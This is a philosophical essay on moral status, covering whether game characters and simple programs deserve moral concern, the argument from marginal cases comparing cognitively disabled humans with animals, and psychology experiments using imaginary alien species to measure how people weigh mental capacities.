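This could just be a reaction to mystery. In *Do Video-Game Characters Matter Morally?*, Brian Tomasik writes that people often stop caring about a system once they understand how it works. He mentions the vivisectionists who cut open animals without anaesthetic because they believed that animals were "just machines". A large, obscure system can seem magical. The game *Doom 3* has about 600,000 lines of code and *Rome 2* about three million, but he warns that most of this code has nothing to do with the characters, and that a programmer can make a trivial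 operation long by writing it badly.

Suppose somebody takes the A* program that plays Mario, gives every variable a nonsense name and adds a million useless lines. Nobody could then follow how it works by reading the code. A person who saw only this version might start to worry about its moral status, but learning where it came from should end the worry, because it was based only on ignorance.

Nobody has a simpler version of the neural network to reveal, so in this case ignorance can justify some concern. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one in a thousand networks that play this well is conscious. Someone who accepted that figure and knew nothing else about a particular network should give it a one-in-a-thousand chance of being conscious. If they had read the code of a hand-written Hero and found nothing that could amount to experience, they would give that Hero a much lower chance.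 They worry more about the network because they lack similar evidence against its being conscious, not because they have found evidence for it. Their concern should therefore be no greater than the general estimate for such networks warrants.

The network's training may provide some evidence, though. Training keeps whatever helps the network play well, including mechanisms that no programmer thought of. If something like pain is useful for avoiding Worms, training might produce it, whereas a hand-written Hero has only what the programmer put in. The programmers also lose the advantage that Braitenberg described, because they built the training procedure but have to study the finished network from the outside, as biologists study a fish.

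Being able to trace a program can also mislead. Muehlhauser recalls that Edgar Allan Poe, writing in 1836 about a chess-playing automaton, argued that no machine could play chess, because calculations follow a fixed course and a game of chess doesn't. Poe couldn't see how mechanical steps could produce good play. Muehlhauser tells the story to people who can't see how brain processes could produce consciousness, but it also applies to a person reading the Hero's code. If functionalism is true, a conscious program also consists of steps that look mindless one at a time. A reader who finds no experience in the code has good evidence only if they would recognize the right kind of program, and Muehlhauser finds every existing theory of consciousness unsatisfying. This problem is minor for a Hero with a health meter but grows as the versions become more sophisticated.

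### When the program resembles his own experience

Muehlhauser also worries when he can follow the program and what it does seems to capture the details of his own experience. He assumes that consciousness is how a certain kind of algorithm feels from the inside. After some thought, he had a very rough mental sketch of a program that, with a lot more work, might have experiences something like his own. He calls this very speculative and gives it little weight.

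A functionalist should take this kind of worry more seriously than the worry about complexity, because it rests on a reason to think the character has moral status. But other people can't check whether a program that hasn't been written matches what one man finds by introspection. Using his own experience as the standard could also lead him to overlook minds unlike his.

Muehlhauser also describes a small agent that the programmer Buck Shlegeris wrote later in 2017, based on some of the same ideas. Unlike the Hero, it has no body and no game to play. A user tells it that it has "experienced" certain colours, each of which has a number from 0 to 255. The part of the program that reasons can access only the differences between these numbers, not the numbers themselves. If the colours are 20, 21 and 200, the agent correctly answers that the first is more like the second than the third. If the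 user asks whether the first colour was 20, it answers "I don't know".

This is meant to resemble the way people can say that red is more like orange than like blue but can't say what red itself is like. The agent, a short program, also concludes that two agents could have swapped colour experiences without either knowing, and that nobody can be mistaken about their own experiences. Philosophers have discussed both ideas at length.

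Muehlhauser doesn't think the agent is "close" to being a moral patient. He had hoped for a series of agents, each with more features of human consciousness, until researchers found it hard to name one that was missing. The project took more work than he expected, and much of the code was there only to make the logic software run. He had guessed that programming a proposed mechanism would clarify something interesting about it perhaps 20% of the time, and he lowered that guess. He also realized that a convincing explanation of even ten mechanisms would be so long that very few people would read it.

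### Tomasik's grain of sand

Tomasik concludes that similar characters matter, though only a tiny amount. He thinks game characters and animals differ in degree rather than kind. If human sentience is like a boulder, he says, a present-day game character's might be like a grain of sand. He finds faint outlines of consciousness wherever a program reads its own state, passes information between its parts or selects actions to reach a goal.

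Tomasik takes his examples from real games. In the shooting game *F.E.A.R.*, a planning program looks for actions that will achieve a character's most important goal. If a soldier and a rat both have the goals of killing the enemy and patrolling, the soldier can attack, but the rat has no means of attacking, so it goes on patrolling. Many game characters also have hit points, much like the Hero's health meter, and some act to protect them. A character in *Pokémon*, for example, may use its turn just to strengthen its defences. Tomasik regards hit points as a crude representation of how well the character is doing.

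He thinks a character that squints and screams only because a programmer scripted it, with no underlying process producing the behaviour, is just acting. By that standard, the name my_pain is no evidence that a character feels pain. He also warns that people may favour game characters over search engines, which also pursue goals, because the characters look like animals.

He thinks current characters matter less than insects and perhaps about as much as plants, though a few elaborate ones approach the simplest insects. He is most interested in characters that learn from reward and punishment, represent some experiences as good and others as bad, and broadcast this information to the rest of the system. Few games had such characters when he wrote.

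If having goals gives something a little moral weight, it is hard to say what has none. The philosopher John Searle pointed out that a falling stone behaves as if it wanted to reach the centre of the earth. He argued that unless we separate real goals from "as-if" goals, we will find minds everywhere. Searle considered that conclusion absurd, but Tomasik accepts it. Tomasik sees no sharp line between real and as-if goals, and thinks it is just more useful to describe some systems as having goals than others.

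He does suggest a way to measure how useful such a description is. Describing a thing as an agent is justified if

length of the description + length of the data given that description < length of the raw data

Suppose the Worm makes 100 moves, and each time it could go to any of eight neighbouring tiles or stay where it is. Recording the moves one by one takes about 317 bits. If we could express "it heads for the Hero", with the rules for obstacles, in 60 bits, and this predicted every move, we would save more than 250 bits. But the Creeper's rules also describe all its moves briefly, without mentioning a goal. The saving therefore shows that the Worm is predictable, but leaves open whether describing it as having a goal works better than listing its rules. Tomasik recognises that a description without goals might sometimes do better, and he isn't sure that moral concern should follow such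 a formula.

A tiny moral weight can still matter if there are enough characters. Some people think that very slight pains, such as pinpricks, never add up to something as bad as torture. Tomasik argues that even on this view the suffering of game characters should add up, because it isn't slight for them. Let w be a being's moral weight, S how badly it suffers by its own standards, and T the level below which suffering is too slight to count. He adds up w × S for every being whose S is above T, rather than only for beings whose w × S is above T.

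For example, suppose T is 10, a human has a weight of 1, a game character has a weight of one millionth, and both suffer at level 90. On his method a billion such characters count for 90,000, as much as a thousand humans, while on the alternative no number of them counts for anything. He puts the character's suffering at 90 because the character would give up almost anything to avoid being shot, if it could make such a choice. This resembles Chalmers's suggestion that a rational blob would find its experience attractive, and it faces the same objection, because a Worm that could weigh its death against other losses would have a very different mind.

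In practice he doesn't rank present-day games among the world's main ethical problems, because the number of characters is limited by the number of people playing, and the characters run at about the same speed as the players.

### Where the two disagree

Muehlhauser and Tomasik are both functionalists who think that consciousness has no sharp boundary and that what to care about depends partly on one's own values. They have the same sort of information about the programs. Each probably knows the other's arguments too, since Open Philanthropy (2016) interviewed Tomasik, as part of Muehlhauser's investigation, about his form of panpsychism, roughly the view that there is some mind in everything.

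Muehlhauser and Tomasik disagree about whether simple versions of the features that matter deserve any moral weight. Muehlhauser compares consciousness to life, which also has a fuzzy boundary. Biologists can argue about viruses and still agree that a pebble isn't alive at all. A wheelbarrow has a wheel and a frame, but that doesn't make it slightly a bicycle. Tomasik thinks that if planning and self-monitoring matter in humans, it is more consistent to give a little weight to rudimentary forms of them elsewhere. He admits that this appeals to a sense of elegance more than to empathy. He once thought it crazy to care about simple programs, but changed his mind as he learned more neuroscience and found no clear place to draw a line.

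Tomasik's argument could still work if planning matters only in a being that also feels something. Suppose we multiply the features instead of adding them, so that a being with no feeling has no moral weight. If the Hero has a thousandth of a human's planning, a thousandth of its self-awareness and a thousandth of its feeling, its weight is one billionth of a human's, which is still more than zero. The weight is zero only if one of the features is completely absent. The result therefore depends largely on whether a health meter counts as a very small amount of feeling or none. Tomasik thinks it is a very small amount, while Muehlhauser apparently thinks it is none.

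More knowledge might not settle this. Tomasik thinks that we decide how much consciousness to see in a physical process, so he can know everything about how the Hero works and still give it the same small weight. His view differs from thinking there is a one-in-a-million chance that the Hero matters as much as a human. That chance has the same expected value as the certainty that the Hero matters a millionth as much, but a good theory of consciousness could remove the uncertainty.

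Tomasik and Muehlhauser both single out programs that learn from rewards, but for different reasons, and only Tomasik's applies to a very simple learner. For example, a Hero's program could keep a table with one number for each possible move from each tile. The program lowers the number if the move leads to a Worm and raises it if the move leads toward the exit. The Hero makes the move with the highest number, apart from an occasional random one, and after enough games it avoids Worms. On Tomasik's view, learning from reward is a reason to give this Hero slightly more weight. Muehlhauser's worry about complexity doesn't apply, because anyone can read the table.

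### A survey after each version

One person's judgments about a series of programs are limited evidence, so Muehlhauser suggests collecting other people's. A programmer would write a program from scratch, in many increasingly complicated versions, and publish all the code. Over a couple of days at a conference, the programmer would explain each version to moral philosophers and experts on consciousness. After each explanation, the listeners would silently record whether they thought that version was conscious, whether they thought it was a moral patient if functionalism is true, and why. A second conference some months later would hold public debates about particular versions.

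The programmer would be there to answer questions, so experts who disagreed could check whether they had understood the program differently. If they had understood it the same way, their reasons might show which feature they disagreed about. If only panpsychists said yes to any version, the organizers would ask the other experts what else a version would need for them to say yes.

A yes-or-no question about moral status would hide the disagreement with Tomasik. He might well say yes to the Creeper, and so would somebody who thought the Creeper mattered as much as a dog. The survey should therefore also ask how much the program matters. Showing everybody the versions in order could also bias the answers, because an expert who has said no to thirty versions, each only slightly different from the last, may say no to the next one just to be consistent. The organizers could show some experts only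 a late version and compare the answers.

Muehlhauser wrote in late 2017 that he and his colleagues didn't intend to continue the programming themselves but would consider funding the right team. It is unclear whether anyone has since run the survey or extended the Hero series.

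## Humans who lack capacities and animals who gain them

Programs like the Hero have so little in common with humans that few people seriously compare the two. Chimpanzees are much closer to us, and some humans probably have mental capacities no greater than a chimpanzee's. Most people think such a human has full moral status and the chimpanzee doesn't. If they are right, the difference in status can't come from what the two minds are like now.

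Most philosophers who make this comparison want to change how people think about animals or abortion, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* points out. Their arguments also have consequences for disabled people, who were not their main concern. The humans they discuss have had severe cognitive disabilities since birth or early childhood and never develop self-consciousness (awareness of oneself as a being that lasts through time) or practical rationality (the capacity to govern one's actions by reasoning about what to do).

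### The argument from marginal cases

The basic argument is known as the argument from marginal cases, and its first part is short:

1. Some humans lack self-consciousness and practical rationality and will never have them.
2. All humans have full moral status.
3. So full moral status doesn't require self-consciousness or practical rationality.

Some people lack the feature, so this top-down test doesn't require imagining its removal. An ordinary adult might still have full moral status because she is rational, while someone else has it for another reason.

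A second part extends the argument to animals:

4. Some animals have mental capacities equal to those of the humans in step 1.
5. Individuals with equal mental capacities have equal moral status.
6. So those animals have full moral status too.

Someone who is sure that no animal has full moral status can reverse this argument. They accept steps 1, 4 and 5, deny step 6, and conclude that the humans described in step 1 don't have full moral status either. Anyone who wants to keep the usual beliefs about both humans and animals must reject step 5 or deny that such humans exist.

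Researchers use many primates in painful and often lethal experiments for human benefit. But if a person can't consent, researchers may not enrol them in potentially harmful research unless the person is likely to benefit, the risk is negligible and a legal representative agrees. This holds even if the person understands no more about the research than a primate does.

### Raising animals or lowering humans

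Tom Regan and Peter Singer mainly use the comparison to raise the status of animals. Regan holds that all beings with such features as beliefs, desires, memory and a sense of the future have the same moral status. Singer gives equal weight to equal interests, whoever has them. On his view, an animal with a greater capacity for enjoyment and suffering may therefore take priority over a human with less.

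In *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*, Lloyd (2021) defends equal moral status for nearly all animals, including humans. Shelly Kagan thinks it is more important to stop a human's toothache than a mouse's, even if both hurt equally. Lloyd agrees, but only because a toothache also keeps the human from working, learning and seeing friends. To exclude such effects, he imagines a human and a dog who stub their toes, feel the same brief pain and immediately forget it. He judges that neither pain matters more. He admits that this case doesn't rule out every ranking of moral status, since a difference in status might affect only serious harms.

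In *Our Fellow Creatures*, McMahan (2005) describes the "moral individualism" he shares with James Rachels. On this view, an individual's own characteristics, not its group, determine how others may treat it. Rachels argued that if a characteristic makes it wrong to treat a human in a certain way, it is equally wrong to treat an animal with that characteristic in that way. Less explicitly, he also applied this reasoning to humans who lack such characteristics. He denied that an infant with Tay-Sachs disease, a fatal disorder of the nervous system, deserves more respect than an intelligent chimpanzee.

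McMahan thinks that beliefs about animals and disabled humans both have to change, but that beliefs about animals should change more. He argues from the case of an anencephalic infant, which is born without cerebral hemispheres and has no capacity for consciousness. If killing this infant is seriously wrong, then by step 5 it is also seriously wrong to kill an animal that could never be conscious, which he finds unacceptable. The example shows that someone who accepts step 5 can't simply raise every animal to the level people now give to humans. But it has little bearing on conscious humans, whose status need not fall just because the infant's does. According to *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status*, McMahan has suggested that human infants and the higher primates have a status between that of most animals and full moral status.

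Curtis and Vehmas, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reject the argument because they are more confident that all humans are equals and rank above animals than that any argument against this is sound. Singer gives such convictions no special authority. Even if Curtis and Vehmas are entitled to their confidence, it gives them a reason to reject step 5 but doesn't explain what is wrong with it.

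### Species membership and the norm for the kind

The simplest alternative to step 5 is that being human is enough for full moral status. Tooley, in *Abortion and Infanticide*, objects that species is no more relevant in itself than race. He says that if we met rational Martians, their different bodies would be no reason to deny them a right to life. But this example shows only that being human isn't necessary. Someone could grant the Martians full moral status and still think that being human is enough.

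Bernard Williams defended a preference for humans, arguing that "it's a human being" gives us a reason to help someone, whereas "he's white" doesn't. Julian Savulescu replies that the first answer seems compelling because we are human ourselves, just as the second may seem compelling to a white supremacist. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since people often appeal to common humanity to oppose racism. However, that appeal is a reason to include humans whom racists leave out, not a reason to leave out other animals.

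In *Radical Cognitive Limitation*, McMahan says he has asked his students why killing someone in the room would be worse than killing a squirrel outside. They always mention capacities such as planning, language or knowing right from wrong, and he can't recall anyone mentioning membership in the human species. This is weak evidence against the view that species membership matters morally, because everyone in the room had those capacities. The students might have mentioned species if he had asked about a person who lacked them.

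A more developed proposal appeals to what is normal for a kind. Carl Cohen, John Finnis and Thomas Scanlon have each defended a version. On this view, a human who can't reason has full moral status because she belongs to a kind whose normal members can. The proposal doesn't favour humans as such, because if dolphins turned out to be a rational species, a dolphin that couldn't reason would also have full moral status.

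McMahan tests the proposal on a case where the norm is bad. Suppose that all humans are born with original sin and deserve Hell unless Jesus saves them, but God creates one woman without this sin, and she never hears of Jesus. It would be unjust to condemn her just because humans are normally sinful. McMahan thinks that if God should judge her by what she is actually like, we should treat other individuals the same way.

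A defender could answer that people must individually deserve punishment, whereas protection may depend on the group someone belongs to. That difference is real, but the defender still has to explain why other people's capacities should protect someone who lacks them.

Lloyd offers a counterexample that doesn't involve punishment. Suppose gene editing splits humanity into A-humans and B-humans, who can no longer interbreed but are otherwise unchanged. By coincidence, every A-human in the next generation is born with a severe and heritable cognitive disability, and so are a few B-humans. If the norm is what is typical of the species, the disabled A-humans have lower moral status than the disabled B-humans. Lloyd finds this implausible, since the two groups have the same disability.

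Some defenders say the norm isn't statistical, so it wouldn't change even if most humans stopped being rational. The A-humans would then keep their status. But if their descendants had the same disability for ten thousand generations, it is hard to see what would still make rationality their norm. If the norm eventually changed, a child could have a lower status than her grandparents even though her mind was exactly like theirs.

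### What a being could have been

Kagan appeals to a fact about the individual instead of the norm for its species. On his theory, as Lloyd describes it, a being's moral status depends partly on the capacities it has, partly on those it stands to develop, and partly on those it could have had. A "modal person" is someone who could have had the capacities of a person, such as rationality and self-consciousness.

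Modal personhood comes in degrees. A woman who suffered severe brain damage in a car crash is a strong modal person, because only the crash would have had to go differently for her to be a person. Kagan says much the same about a man whose disability has a genetic cause, since a small change to his genome would have been enough. Lloyd's dog Fido is a very weak modal person, because Fido could have become a person only with a very different genome, or in a world where dogs routinely received a gene therapy that made them rational. The theory also gives the right result for the A-humans, who could easily have been born without the mutation.

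One difficulty is that some philosophers think a different genome would have produced a different individual. If so, the man could never have been a person, but someone with exactly the same mind whose disability came from an infection in the womb could have been. Their moral status would then differ because of how their disabilities arose, even though this makes no difference to their present lives. Kagan is inclined to deny that a person's genome is essential in this way.

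DeGrazia's more basic objection is that even if the man has had terrible luck in narrowly missing out on being a person, it isn't clear why such bad luck should give anyone moral status. Kagan's theory matches common beliefs about disabled humans and dogs, but many other theories could be designed to match them too.

DeGrazia and McMahan also point out that technology could make animals into near misses. If the gene therapy for dogs were cheap and routine, and Fido missed his appointment because of a flat tyre, he could very easily have been a person. His moral status should then be much higher than that of a dog today with the same mind. Someone who finds this absurd will have trouble using near misses to explain the status of disabled humans.

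### Kittay and the appeal to relationships

Eva Kittay, a philosopher who writes on disability and care, thinks it is a mistake to look only at the individual. She says members of our species share a form of life, including activities, hopes, fears and ways of knowing the world and one another. McMahan answers that people with the most severe cognitive disabilities don't share in language and culture any more than animals do, and that if a looser kind of participation is enough, some animals qualify too. He quotes the philosopher George Pitcher, who adopted two dogs with his partner and called them their "surrogate children".

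In earlier work, Kittay proposed that the capacity to give and receive love matters for moral status. This criterion includes many people who can't reason, and the capacity seems valuable in itself. The criterion probably also includes Pitcher's dogs, and it excludes humans who can't respond to anyone.

Scanlon argues that anyone born to humans is related to us in a way that gives us reason to treat them as we treat other humans. But only humans have this reason. A Martian who treated disabled humans as we treat animals would not violate any requirement of this relationship, though it might wrong the people who love those humans.

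McMahan accepts that parents owe more to their own child than strangers do, and that strangers should respect this. He doubts that sharing a species is a relationship of the same kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a disabled person would lose any protection based on family ties if her relatives died or abandoned her.

Some of Kittay's allies say that disabled people share our common life because we recognize them as fellow creatures. McMahan objects that their moral status would then have been lower when societies hid them in dismal institutions. His objection seems decisive against making moral status depend on recognition, because those institutions wronged people who already mattered. A relationship can explain why a particular person owes someone special care, but it is much less suited to explaining why someone matters for her own sake.

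### Using real people as test cases

Kittay also questions step 1. She says she doesn't know what it means for a human to have the cognition of an animal, and doubts that anyone can say with certainty that a particular human does. Some people with severe cognitive disabilities, for example, clearly appreciate music.

McMahan replies by appealing to human development. A fetus that has just become conscious has no self-consciousness, understands no signs and can't reason about means and ends, while an adult chimpanzee has each of these capacities to some degree. A few years later, the child surpasses the chimpanzee in all of them. Because development is gradual, their capacities are probably broadly comparable for some period in between. A genetic defect or an injury could stop development during that period or earlier. McMahan also says that people who appreciate music may not belong to the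 group he has in mind, and that whether this capacity affects moral status is a further question.

His argument makes it likely that such humans exist, but it doesn't identify any. Tests can miss unusual or nonverbal forms of thought, and people tend to underestimate anyone with a cognitive disability. Relatives and professionals report that the more time they spend with people who at first seemed unresponsive, the more they notice those people's interests, desires and moods.

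Disability scholars also object to the practice itself. Licia Carlson, for instance, finds the comparisons with animals unnecessary and offensive. Kittay and Sophia Wong argue that philosophers can't avoid the problem by saying they mean only an imaginary group, because readers will apply the descriptions to real people. McMahan apologizes at the start of one paper for the pain his claims will cause relatives.

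The harm may go beyond offence. People with cognitive disabilities develop partly in response to others who talk to them and expect an answer. If carers and teachers come to believe that someone has the mind of an animal, they may stop trying, and that person may develop less than she could have. Partly for this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a strong presumption that every human has full moral status. This fits step 5, since the presumption rests on doubt about whether any two individuals have equal capacities. Its weakness is that it would lose much of its support if we had perfect tests.

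All of this makes the argument harder to use, though it doesn't show that the argument is invalid. People are most confident that a human has full moral status when they think of real people, but the capacities of those people are uncertain. Philosophers can remove the uncertainty by imagining a human who definitely has a chimpanzee's mind. They are then less justified in being confident about that human's moral status, because nobody has ever knowingly met such a person.

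### Tooley's kitten

Thought experiments that add capacities to an animal avoid using disabled people as examples. Tooley imagines injecting a kitten's brain with a chemical that makes the kitten grow into a cat with a human-like brain, able to think and use language. He uses the case to argue against the claim that the potential to develop such abilities is enough for a right to life, a claim that would protect every normal human fetus.

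Tooley is writing about the right to life, and not about moral status in general. He thinks that killing a newborn kitten isn't seriously wrong, but that torturing one for an hour would be monstrous. In the terms used here, the kitten has partial moral status. His argument has four steps:

1. A cat that has grown up after the injection has the same right to life as an adult human, because there is no morally significant difference between them.
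2. It isn't seriously wrong to leave a newborn kitten uninjected and kill it. The existence of the chemical doesn't make killing kittens any worse than it is now.
3. Suppose a kitten receives the injection by accident. If it isn't seriously wrong not to start the process, it isn't seriously wrong to stop it before the new capacities appear, either with a neutralizing chemical or by killing the kitten.
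4. A human fetus or newborn that lacks those capacities has the same potential as the injected kitten. If killing it is seriously wrong, its potential can't be the reason.

The third step depends on what Tooley calls the moral symmetry principle. Suppose a process has only one morally significant outcome, and starting or stopping it takes almost no effort. Tooley then sees no moral difference between deliberately stopping the process and deliberately not starting it, if the motive is the same. He supports this with the example of a man who wants Smith dead. Tooley thinks the man is just as bad if he happily lets a bomb kill Smith without warning him as he would be if he shot Smith.

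Tooley may be right about the kitten, but defenders of potential can deny that his principle applies to it. The principle covers only processes whose single morally significant outcome comes at the end, and they think something significant has already happened once the kitten has the potential to become a person. In their view, stopping the process in an injected kitten wrongs a potential person, but leaving an uninjected kitten alone does not, because that kitten has no such potential. Tooley's argument is therefore most persuasive to readers who already feel that the injection alone changes nothing important.

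Many readers probably do feel this. The case is useful because it adds potential several months before any new capacity, whereas a human fetus has its potential from the start. Tooley thinks this difference in timing is irrelevant. Others might say that potential counts only if it belongs to a being's nature, which would again make moral status depend on what is normal for the being's kind.

Tooley's alternative to potential is that a being has a right to life only if it has the concept of a self that continues through time and believes that it is such a self. He reasons that a right to something requires being able to want it, and that nobody who lacks that concept can want to go on existing. Newborn humans lack it, so he concludes that they have no right to life. The kitten case alone doesn't support this criterion. The kitten could already feel, and the chemical gives it thought, language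 and self-consciousness together, so any of these might explain the adult cat's right to life.

### McMahan's Superchimp

In *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice*, McMahan imagines a "Superchimp," a chimpanzee that gains the mental and emotional capacities of a normal ten-year-old child through genetic engineering. After some years, brain damage reduces it to the level of an ordinary chimpanzee, and it lives contentedly among other chimpanzees.

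McMahan invented the Superchimp case to find out what makes an individual unfortunate, not what moral status it has. Most people think that a human born with a chimpanzee's capacities is unfortunate and that the chimpanzee isn't. The usual explanation is that we must compare an individual's well-being with what the normal capacities of its species make possible. On that view, once an injury took away its added capacities, Superchimp would be no worse off than any other chimpanzee. McMahan thinks it would clearly be worse off, just as a human would be after a similar loss.

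He then supposes that many Superchimps exist and breed until they outnumber ordinary chimpanzees. The norm for the species would rise, making the ordinary chimpanzees unfortunate although nothing in their lives had changed, which he considers absurd. Calling the Superchimps a new species doesn't help, because humans with a heritable cognitive disability would then have to be a new species too. Defenders can avoid the absurd result by denying that norms are statistical, but they must again explain what fixes the norm, as they had to with the A-humans.

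McMahan prefers to compare an individual's well-being with the level its own highest capacities would allow. These include capacities it has had and capacities it was born with the potential to have. On this account, the injured Superchimp is unfortunate, but a human born with severe cognitive disabilities is not necessarily so.

He admits that this can look arbitrary. Two infants could have the same limited minds and the same prospects, one because of brain damage after birth and the other because of its genes. On his account, only the brain-damaged infant is unfortunate. He defends this by supposing that doctors can give only one of them normal capacities, and judges it more important to repair the damaged brain than to enlarge the other. Readers who would toss a coin to decide which infant to treat have a reason to reject his account.

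McMahan also concedes that he can't say exactly what counts as native potential. If eye transplants were routine, we would say that people born with defective eyes have the potential to see. If a drug supplied a chemical that someone's brain lacked, we would say that it awakened abilities already there. It is unclear whether the same is true of growing new brain tissue or grafting it from another brain. Tooley's chemical falls somewhere in this range. If a drug can awaken abilities already there in a human brain, a defender of potential has to explain why Tooley's injection doesn't do the same for a kitten. If it does, every kitten had the potential all along.

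Grau, in *McMahan on Speciesism and Deprivation*, argues that McMahan should accept species as a legitimate basis for comparison, since McMahan's framework already includes comparisons with others. McMahan says, for example, that if everyone else woke up with greatly increased intelligence, the one person left out would be unfortunate. He limits such comparisons to groups a person identifies with, and people with the most severe disabilities can't identify with a group. But even if Grau is right that these people are unfortunate as humans, DeGrazia's objection still applies, because misfortune doesn't explain moral status.

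The Superchimp case bears more directly on moral status if we consider the animal before its injury, as McMahan later did. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* agrees that the uninjured Superchimp should have the same status as a ten-year-old human. If so, full moral status doesn't require belonging to a species whose normal members are rational. But like the Martian case, this one doesn't show whether belonging to such a species is sufficient.

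### A human and a chimpanzee with equal minds

Removing features from a human mind and adding them to a simple one can produce individuals with the same capacities but different pasts. Suppose the four individuals below all have the mind of an ordinary chimpanzee, and nothing can change this.

| Possible basis for moral status | Ordinary chimpanzee | Injured Superchimp | Human with a genetic condition | Human injured as an adult |
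|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present capacities | Chimpanzee's | Chimpanzee's | Chimpanzee's | Chimpanzee's |
| Highest capacities so far | Chimpanzee's | Ten-year-old child's | Chimpanzee's | Human adult's |
| Potential to develop | None | None | None | None |
| Norm for the species | Chimpanzee's | Chimpanzee's | Human's | Human's |
| Could have been a person | Hardly | Easily | Easily, if different genes were possible | Easily |

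The injured adult's history can justify treating her differently from the ordinary chimpanzee. She may have made plans and promises, or said how she wanted to live if she were injured, and other people may still owe it to her to respect that. The Superchimp may have done the same, so anyone who honours her past wishes but ignores the Superchimp's is relying on species, not history. This justification also doesn't apply to the human with the genetic condition, who never had a different mind.

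Potential doesn't help here either, since none of the four has any. It does distinguish a healthy newborn human from a chimpanzee, but anyone who relies on it has to say whether Tooley's injected kitten gains the same protection.

So if the human with the genetic condition has a higher moral status than the ordinary chimpanzee, the reason must be the norm for her species or the fact that she could have been a person. Lloyd presents this as a dilemma for everyone who ranks humans above animals. If they base status on actual capacities, some humans rank with animals, but if they base it on something else, it is hard to see why that other thing should matter so much. The dilemma doesn't prove that the species norm and what she could have been are irrelevant, but the main support for using them is that they lead to the conclusion people already believe.

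Humans may have good reasons to help a human before a chimpanzee with an equal mind that don't depend on her moral status. She may have parents who love her, and in real life nobody could be sure that her mind was no richer than the chimpanzee's. To exclude these reasons, suppose that a Martian with no ties to either species can save only one of them and knows that their minds are equal. Neither has family or friends, and both would have equally good lives. If the Martian may toss a coin, our preference for the human came from our relationship to her or from doubts about her capacities. Anyone who thinks the Martian must save the human has to explain why her species, or what she could have been, matters even to a stranger.

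## Experiments with imaginary aliens and other feature-by-feature comparisons

Philosophers mostly test cases like the Martian's choice on themselves, their students and their readers. Psychologists have put similar choices to hundreds of people, changing one feature at a time and measuring how much the answers change. Imaginary aliens suit this kind of experiment because participants have no experience of them as pets or food, and researchers can decide exactly how two species differ.

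### Two species in a fire

Mazor, Risoli and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Markers of Consciousness Shape Moral Status Judgments*, ran three such experiments with 652 English-speaking adults. In the first, scientists on a distant planet have sorted several alien species into eight pairs. The two species in a pair are the same except for two differences, which give one species more of some feature. Five of the features are mental capacities from a classification of animal consciousness by the philosopher Jonathan Birch and colleagues:

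- Visual richness. Both species can see, but only one can tell apart very similar shades of red and connect a flash of light with a treat that comes a second later.
- Evaluative richness. Both have good and bad moods, but only one looks away from angry faces when in a bad mood and puts up with more cold to get sweeter berries.
- Unity. Only one can recognise by touch a fruit it has only seen, and use with its right eye what it learned with its left.
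- Temporality. Only one picks out a key that it can use later and waits for unripe berries to ripen.
- Selfhood. Only one rubs off a fleck of dirt that it sees on its forehead in a mirror, and tries to hide when its neighbours catch it stealing food.

The other three pairs differ in physical traits. In one pair, one species weighs 45 kg and the other 1 gram. In another, one species has two limbs and side-by-side eyes, and the other has five limbs and eyes set one above the other. In the third, one species has red blood and the same DNA bases as humans, and the other has yellow blood and different bases.

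For each pair, participants described the difference in their own words. They then read that a fire had trapped a group of each species and that the scientists could save only one group. After choosing which group to save, they rated how conscious each species was on a scale from 1 to 100. The researchers deliberately didn't define "conscious".

The group of aliens with the feature, such as the ability to recognise themselves in a mirror, always had ten members. The size of the other group depended on what earlier participants had chosen, a method known as a staircase. It started at ten, grew by one each time a participant saved the group with the feature, and shrank by one each time a participant saved the other group. In a long chain of participants, the number should settle around the point where people are as likely to save one group as the other. If it settles at fifteen, people are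 as likely to save ten aliens with the feature as fifteen without it. If people cared only about saving as many as possible, it would stay near ten, because everyone who saw eleven would save the eleven.

The balance point describes the participants as a group, so it can hide a minority who answer differently. Suppose 30% of people would save the self-aware aliens whatever the numbers, and 70% would always save the larger group. The balance point would still be near 10, because most people shown a group of eleven would save it.

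### Fifty people in short chains

Experiment 1 had 50 participants in five chains of ten. Experiment 2 had 212 in two chains of just over a hundred, and each pair of species differed in one finding instead of two. For each feature, the table gives the number of aliens without it that were set against ten aliens with it. The figure for Experiment 1 is the number at the end of the experiment, and the figure for Experiment 2 is the average after the researchers discarded the first ten steps of each chain.

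| Feature | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Visual richness | 14.4 | Telling similar things apart 16.2, learning despite a delay 14.6 |
| Unity | 13.6 | Not tested |
| Temporality | 13.6 | Not tested |
| Biological likeness to humans | 13.6 | DNA 12.2, blood colour 10.9 |
| Evaluative richness | 12.0 | Not tested |
| Selfhood | 11.6 | Mirror 12.6, hiding 9.7 |
| Appearance | About 10 | Position of eyes 11.1, number of limbs 10.1 |
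| Size | About 10 | Not tested |

Mazor and colleagues warn that the chains in Experiment 1 had probably not converged, so the first column doesn't give real exchange rates. A chain of ten choices can't end above 20, however strongly people feel. An average of 14.4 means only that roughly seven in ten choices favoured the aliens with better sight. With longer chains, the average might have been higher.

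To check whether chance could explain the results, the researchers simulated 10,000 groups of participants who saved the larger group 80% of the time and otherwise chose at random. The average differed from 10 by more than 1 in under 4% of the simulations and never went above 12. They concluded that all five mental capacities and biological likeness had affected people's choices, and that size and appearance had no clear effect. The order of the capacities is much less certain. Four different answers out of fifty would close the gap between unity and evaluative richness.

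An affective sentientist can accept the modest result for evaluative richness, because both species in that pair have moods, enjoy sweet berries and dislike the cold. The pair compares complicated feelings with simpler ones, and an affective sentientist can say that both species are well above the threshold. The consciousness comparison is similar. The average rating was about 76 out of 100, so few participants can have thought they were choosing between a conscious being and a zombie.

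### Sharp eyes and mirrors

In Experiment 1, the selfhood pair raised ratings of consciousness by about 17 points, more than any other pair. Surprisingly, of the five mental capacities, it had the smallest effect on whom people saved. Experiment 2 therefore tested its two parts separately and left out the scientists' interpretations of their findings.

Recognising oneself in a mirror again had the largest effect on ratings of consciousness. But ten aliens that could do so counted for only as much as 12.6 that couldn't, while ten that could tell similar shades apart counted for as much as 16.2 that couldn't. The averages for the mirror also differed between the two chains, at 13.6 and 11.5. Hiding after a theft raised the consciousness rating by about 8 points but gave the aliens no advantage in the fire.

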